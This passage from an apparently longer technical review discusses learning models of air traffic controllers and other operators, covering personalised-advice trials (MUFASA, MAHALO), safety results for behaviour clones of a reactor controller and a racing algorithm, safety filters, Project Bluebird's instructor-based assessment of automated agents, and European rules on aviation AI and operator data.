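| Inverse reinforcement learning | Situations and commands | Reward weights, and often a policy | Usually, for planning | The command that best serves the estimated goals |
| Learning from comparisons | Choices between solutions | Reward weights, and often a policy | Yes, to generate solutions and to plan | The command that best serves the estimated goals |
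| Combined method | Any of the above | A policy that balances reward and resemblance | Usually, for practice | A compromise between the two |
| Designed reward alone | Nothing | A policy | Yes, for practice | The command that best serves the engineers' goals |

The learning method doesn't determine who has the final say. If a model predicts the turn an air traffic controller would give an aircraft, a company could display that turn as a suggestion that lapses unless the controller accepts it, send it to the aircraft unless the controller vetoes it, or send it without involving the controller.

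Tools that give air traffic controllers personalised advice are still experimental. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems in use warn of possible conflicts and predict flight paths but don't suggest what to do. The evidence on personalised advice therefore comes from simulations.

### Replaying controllers' own solutions

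The European project MUFASA avoided building a personal model of each air traffic controller by replaying the controller's own earlier solutions. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the experiment. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first resolved conflicts by hand in short simulated scenarios. Two weeks later they faced the same conflicts, with the map rotated and the waypoints renamed, and received advice that they believed came from a computer. Half of the advice was the controller's own earlier solution, and the rest was a colleague's solution that worked but used a different aircraft, type of command or direction.

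Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, taking 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9 for their colleagues'. Afterwards they said they hadn't recognised the replays.

This is good evidence that controllers accept advice more often when it resembles their own solutions, but the 18-point gap probably overstates the benefit because the researchers deliberately chose colleagues' solutions that differed from the controller's own. A typical colleague would often have agreed. The amount of traffic mattered about as much. Controllers accepted 74.6% of all advice in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones, so a high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that advice suits the individual controller.

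In half of the runs, the advice took effect only if the controller accepted it within 15 seconds. In the other half, it took effect unless the controller vetoed it. The researchers merged the two conditions in their analysis, so the acceptance rates don't show whether the default made a difference.

More surprisingly, controllers rejected about a quarter of their own solutions. To find out why, Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, had 14 Swedish controllers and trainees each solve the same right-angle conflict four times. Ten followed the same general pattern every time, but the test was generous, since the researchers counted people as consistent if they fitted any one of four patterns. Only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Consistency therefore depends on how finely the modeller describes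 a solution, since a controller who always sends one aircraft behind the other may still vary which aircraft they turn and at what angle.

A bias against computers doesn't seem to explain the rejections. Experienced controllers said in a questionnaire that they slightly preferred advice from a person, but they didn't act on that preference in the simulation. Resemblance also had weaker effects in the follow-up than in the first experiment. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* reports that nine trainees accepted their own solutions more often than other people's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

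A model that learned a controller's usual choice from many encounters could give better personal advice than a replay of a single recorded solution, provided that the controller has a usual choice. The recorded solution may be a slip, or the controller may have found a better one since.

### The MAHALO trial

MAHALO, the successor to MUFASA, tried to generate personalized advice with machine learning. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report a trial with 34 professional controllers in Italy and Sweden. They excluded two because of faulty data, which left 18 Italians and 14 Swedes.

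Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, made up of six scenarios repeated six times. Every scenario contained two aircraft at the same altitude heading for the same point. The researchers then prepared three kinds of advice:

- Personal advice was meant to come from a network trained on one controller's solutions, as in the earlier Delft experiment with students. The networks were unstable with so little data, so the researchers examined each controller's six solutions to a conflict and wrote the advice by hand from the patterns they found.
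- Group advice did come from a trained network. The Italian version learned from 720 solutions and the Swedish version from 1,296, including the Italian ones.
- Optimised advice used no controller data. A reinforcement learning agent adjusted the settings of a standard conflict-resolution algorithm to avoid losses of separation and keep detours short.

The same controllers returned four to six weeks later. An automated agent now handled routine traffic, and the controllers had to respond to its advice about conflicts. The researchers combined the three kinds of advice with three levels of explanation, giving nine conditions. The lowest level was a line showing the advised heading. The next added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the highest also added text on how far apart the aircraft would pass. Each controller faced all nine conditions in two of the original conflicts, with crossing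 angles of 68 and 134 degrees, for 18 runs.

Controllers could accept a turn as it was, alter the angle, reverse its direction or change altitude instead. The Swedish controllers could also reject the advice and work with the other aircraft. After responding, they rated how far they agreed with the advice on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured how much each controller changed the separation that the advice aimed for:

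| Runs | Agreement ratings | Average change to the planned separation, in nautical miles |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Optimised above personal and group | Optimised 0.54, group 1.52, personal 1.62 |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No overall difference | No significant difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Personal and optimised above group | Personal 0.70, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | Personal and group above optimised | Significantly larger for optimised than for the others |

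Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes an adviser more acceptable and easier to work with. The results of the Swedish runs support this, and controllers in those runs also responded faster to personal than to group advice in the 68-degree conflict. But controllers clearly agreed more with personal than with optimised advice in only one of the four sets of runs, and in another they clearly agreed less.

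The most likely reason for the mixed results is that the optimised advice differed between the two countries. The researchers had changed the options available to the agent. In Italy it advised small, early turns that left 6.6 or 7.7 miles between the aircraft. In Sweden it acted later than most controllers would have and aimed for more than 10 miles.

The researchers tested the importance of separation by dividing controllers according to how close their own usual margin was to the optimised one. The closer group generally responded better. In the Italian 134-degree runs with the fullest explanation, for example, half of the closer group left the planned separation unchanged, while the median change in the other group was 2.57 miles. Seven measures, three levels of explanation and four sets of runs give 84 comparisons, of which about four would look significant by chance. The researchers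 found 11 significant differences, one of them in the opposite direction. The pattern is probably real, but the individual results are not very reliable.

More explanation had no significant main effect on acceptance, though acceptance tended to fall. This makes sense if the explanation shows how far the advice is from what the controller prefers. A controller who sees that a turn will leave 10 miles of separation, when they normally leave 7, has a reason to change it. Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation works, because a good explanation should also help people reject unsuitable advice.

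The trial does not directly compare imitation learning with reward learning. It used no trained model of an individual controller: the personal advice was made by hand, and the only trained imitation model used pooled data. The optimised adviser used a designed reward rather than one estimated from the controllers' choices. Each controller had already solved the final conflicts six times, so the personal advice only had to repeat a known pattern. The trial therefore does not show whether a model could predict that controller's choices in a new conflict. A better trial would fit an imitation model and a reward function to the same controller's recordings, use both to generate advice for unfamiliar conflicts, and keep the timing and display identical.

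The results suggest that a personal reward function should include target separation. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (2023), Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues recommend it as a preference that a tool could adjust for each controller while optimising the rest of the solution. They advise against making resemblance to the controller the main aim, because a tool that only copies the controller could make the system less efficient.

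Automation that resembles a controller's own style can also hide faults. Westin warns that personalised automation can increase trust regardless of how well it performs. A controller who habitually turns aircraft late may readily accept advice to turn late. Individual styles can also be a drawback because controllers often work in pairs and need to anticipate what their partner will do.

### An accurate copy can still be unsafe

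A person can reject a model's advice, but if the model sends commands directly, rare errors matter much more, and average accuracy may not reveal them. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated nuclear reactor. The cloned expert was an algorithm, not a human operator.

The task was to adjust a pressurised water reactor as demand for electricity changed. The controller could add boron to the cooling water, which slows the nuclear reaction, or dilute the boron already there. It also had to keep the power distribution in the core within a strict limit. The expert algorithm predicted the reactor's behaviour and solved an optimisation problem at every step. This took about six minutes of computing for 48 hours of operation, whereas a clone could choose its commands almost instantly.

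The researchers trained four clones on about 80,000 of the expert's decisions, then added corrections in situations that the clones reached themselves. They tested each clone on 1,000 simulated runs of 48 hours:

| Clone | Average difference from the expert's commands | Runs within the limit, clone alone | Runs within the limit, clone plus optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.80% | 94.1% | 100% |
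| Larger standard network | 0.98% | 92.2% | 99.6% |
| Separate parts for fast and slow variables | 0.78% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Separate parts, with less overlap between features | 0.68% | 95.3% | 100% |

The clone that matched the expert most closely broke the reactor's limit in 4.7% of runs, more than twice as often as the safest clone. A clone can differ little from the expert on average and still occasionally send a command in the wrong direction when the reactor is already close to its limit. If each 48-hour run carried the same independent risk, even the safest clone would have a 28% chance of breaking the limit at least once in a 30-day month.

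In the last column, the clone supplied only a first guess, which the expert algorithm improved before acting. This cut computing time by about 15% and brought three of the clones up to 100%. This is a sensible way to use a clone in a hazardous system, but it wouldn't preserve much of an operator's style, because the final command comes from the optimiser. The operator's habits would affect that command only where several solutions were about equally good.

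### Adding limits to a model

When engineers don't have an optimiser to correct the model, they can add a safety filter. For each state s, they first work out C(s), the set of actions after which the system can still stay within its limits. If the model proposes action a, the filter outputs the closest member of that set:

a_safe = the action a′ in C(s) that minimises ‖a′ − a‖².

Suppose a clone proposes turning an aircraft 12 degrees, but only turns of at least 15 degrees are safe. The filter changes the turn to 15 degrees, but would leave a proposed turn of 20 degrees unchanged. It works the same way whether the proposal came from a clone or a planner, so engineers can combine it with any of the methods in the first table. The filter requires a model of how the system moves, even when used with behavioural cloning, which doesn't otherwise require one.

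Cao and Borrelli (2026) point out in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* that frequent interventions by a filter can push the system far from its intended path. This is another source of distribution shift for a clone, because the operator may never have demonstrated what to do from there.

Cao and Borrelli therefore looked for ways to make the clone itself safer during training. They cloned an algorithm that drives a simulated racing car, and counted an episode as unsafe if the car left the permitted part of the track or faced the wrong way. None of the clones had a filter when tested:

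| Driver | Unsafe episodes | Average lap, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Expert algorithm | 25.8% | 5.171 |
| Expert with a filter | 0% | 5.219 |
| Clone of the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Clone of the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Clone with a safety penalty, at its best setting | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Clone with separate safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 |

The fourth row is the most relevant to modelling people. The filtered expert never broke a limit, yet its clone did so in one episode in 15. Real controllers rarely lose separation, so their recordings are more like the filtered expert's than the original's, and a clone trained on them may still be unsafe.

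The penalty method adds a term to the cloning loss that grows with the distance between the clone's action and the nearest safe action. The term's weight is hard to choose because a small weight lets the clone act unsafely when that matches the operator more closely, while a large one can make training unstable. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 10 increased the share of unsafe episodes from 5.8% to 20.7%.

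Cao and Borrelli's method handles the two aims separately. It takes one training step towards the expert's actions, then up to eight steps that pull the clone's actions towards their filtered versions, and repeats. They prove that this works under certain conditions, which the racing task didn't meet. The improvement seems to have come mainly from the training data, because a clone that was safer early in training reached safer situations, where the expert then demonstrated what to do. The guarantees also cover only the training situations, so Cao and Borrelli still recommend a filter as a fallback when the clone is in use.

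With reward learning, engineers can restrict the planner to safe actions. This is more dependable than adding a penalty to the estimated reward, because other goals can outweigh a penalty. In the running example, a 1-point penalty for an unsafe turn would be smaller than the 1.10 points the controller loses for a four-mile detour.

Limits also matter when estimating the reward. Suppose the narrow turn was unsafe in 10 of the controller's 40 encounters with geometry 1, because of a third aircraft. The controller had to make the wide turn in those cases, so only 20 of the 30 wide turns were a free choice. The reward should therefore be estimated from the 30 encounters where both turns were safe. The controller turned wide in 67% of those, compared with 75% of all 40. A modeller who overlooked this would treat the 10 forced turns as preferences and overestimate the advantage of the wide turn.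 A clone needs the same correction if its inputs don't include the third aircraft.

When engineers test a new procedure on a simulated controller, a filter would remove the errors they need to see. In geometry 1, a filter that rules out the narrow turn would raise the simulated controller's share of wide turns from 75% to 100%, and engineers would not see what happens after the 25% of turns that would have been narrow. Any filter in such a test should represent equipment that the real control room would have.

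### How instructors judge safety

All of these methods depend on someone defining what is safe. In Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air navigation company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, instructors judge automated controllers by the standards they apply to trainees. The assessment is based on NATS's five-month introductory course, which follows the UK regulator's requirements.

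An agent controls three 30-minute exercises that its developers haven't seen. Instructors write a report on each one, and a certified assessor then grades the agent as satisfactory or unsatisfactory in safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. The agent must be satisfactory in all four to pass. The assessment leaves out radio communication and human factors, which trainees also have to pass.

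Carvell and colleagues tested two agents. Hawk follows rules that engineers wrote after interviewing experts, and Falcon searches for efficient routes that meet a set of constraints. Neither had learned from recordings of operators. In January 2025, Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination, and Hawk was not satisfactory in any category. By August, after changes based on instructors' comments, Hawk was satisfactory in every category except safety.

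Both agents kept the aircraft apart throughout. They failed on safety because the course requires controllers to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that remain safe even if the controller gives no further instructions. For example, a controller can let an aircraft climb to 1,000 feet below another one that is crossing its path, and then clear it higher once they have passed. If the controller instead clears it all the way up because the timing looks right, the aircraft may never come too close, but a slow pilot response or a change in wind could make the plan unsafe. The assessor found six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction in Hawk's runs.

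Neither a filter that checks only the distances between aircraft nor a reward that penalises only losses of separation, like the one in Hermans's experiments, would have detected a problem in these runs. Recordings of good controllers contain many examples of fail-safe instructions, which is an argument for using operator data even when engineers could write a reward. But a clone that learned to give such instructions without learning the reason for them might still fail to give them in an unfamiliar situation.

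The project used operator data to check the test itself. The researchers fed instructions from trainees' recorded exercises into their simulator and compared the resulting flight paths with the originals. The average horizontal error was less than 0.3 nautical miles in all three exercises. They also had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 runs, a mix of trainee and agent replays. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, which is moderate agreement, and they were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees.

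The assessment measures competence, so a model of an individual controller would also need a test of how closely it resembles that person. The two tests could conflict, because Falcon lost marks for controlling partly because its solutions didn't look like the techniques taught on the course. An accurate model of an experienced controller with unusual but safe habits might lose marks for the same reason.

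### European rules on operator data

European aviation rules for AI are still being developed. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its Article 108 amends the basic regulation on aviation safety. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded to the Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) explains that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning, which matters for designed rewards and most combined methods.

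EASA (2026) classifies systems mainly by their role. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. A clone that suggests turns would therefore belong to Level 1, but it would move to Level 2 if it gave the instructions itself while a controller supervised.

EASA expects developers to control how they collect, select and label data, and to show that the data represents the conditions of use. For a personal model, that would presumably mean recordings from the operator's night shifts and from both busy and quiet periods. Developers also have to watch for changes in performance after a system enters service. If every controller has a personal model that engineers regularly retrain, this could mean checking hundreds of slightly different systems. MAHALO coordinator Stefano Bonelli considers it nearly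 impossible to inspect every parameter of even one neural network for certification, according to CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*.

Human oversight also has to be workable. EASA asks for clear responsibilities, training and a way to override the system, and warns that placing a person in the loop is not enough. The controllers in MAHALO wanted to inspect advice before accepting it. Cocchioni and colleagues argue that people responsible for safety need the authority to change or reject what a tool proposes, even if their changes sometimes make good advice slightly worse.

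EASA's 2026 account mentions personal data under ethics, but sets no specific rules for recording individual controllers or training models on their logs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation still applies, and under it a log that identifies a controller is personal data. The company needs a legal basis to use the log, and can't freely reuse recordings it made for another purpose, such as investigating accidents.

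Further rules can apply depending on what the model is used for. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, which could cover a tool that alerts a supervisor when an operator departs from their usual behaviour. A company could build that tool from the same recordings, and even the same clone, as one that only advises the operator. Operators who expect managers to use their logs in appraisals may also work more cautiously than usual, and a model trained on those logs would copy the caution.
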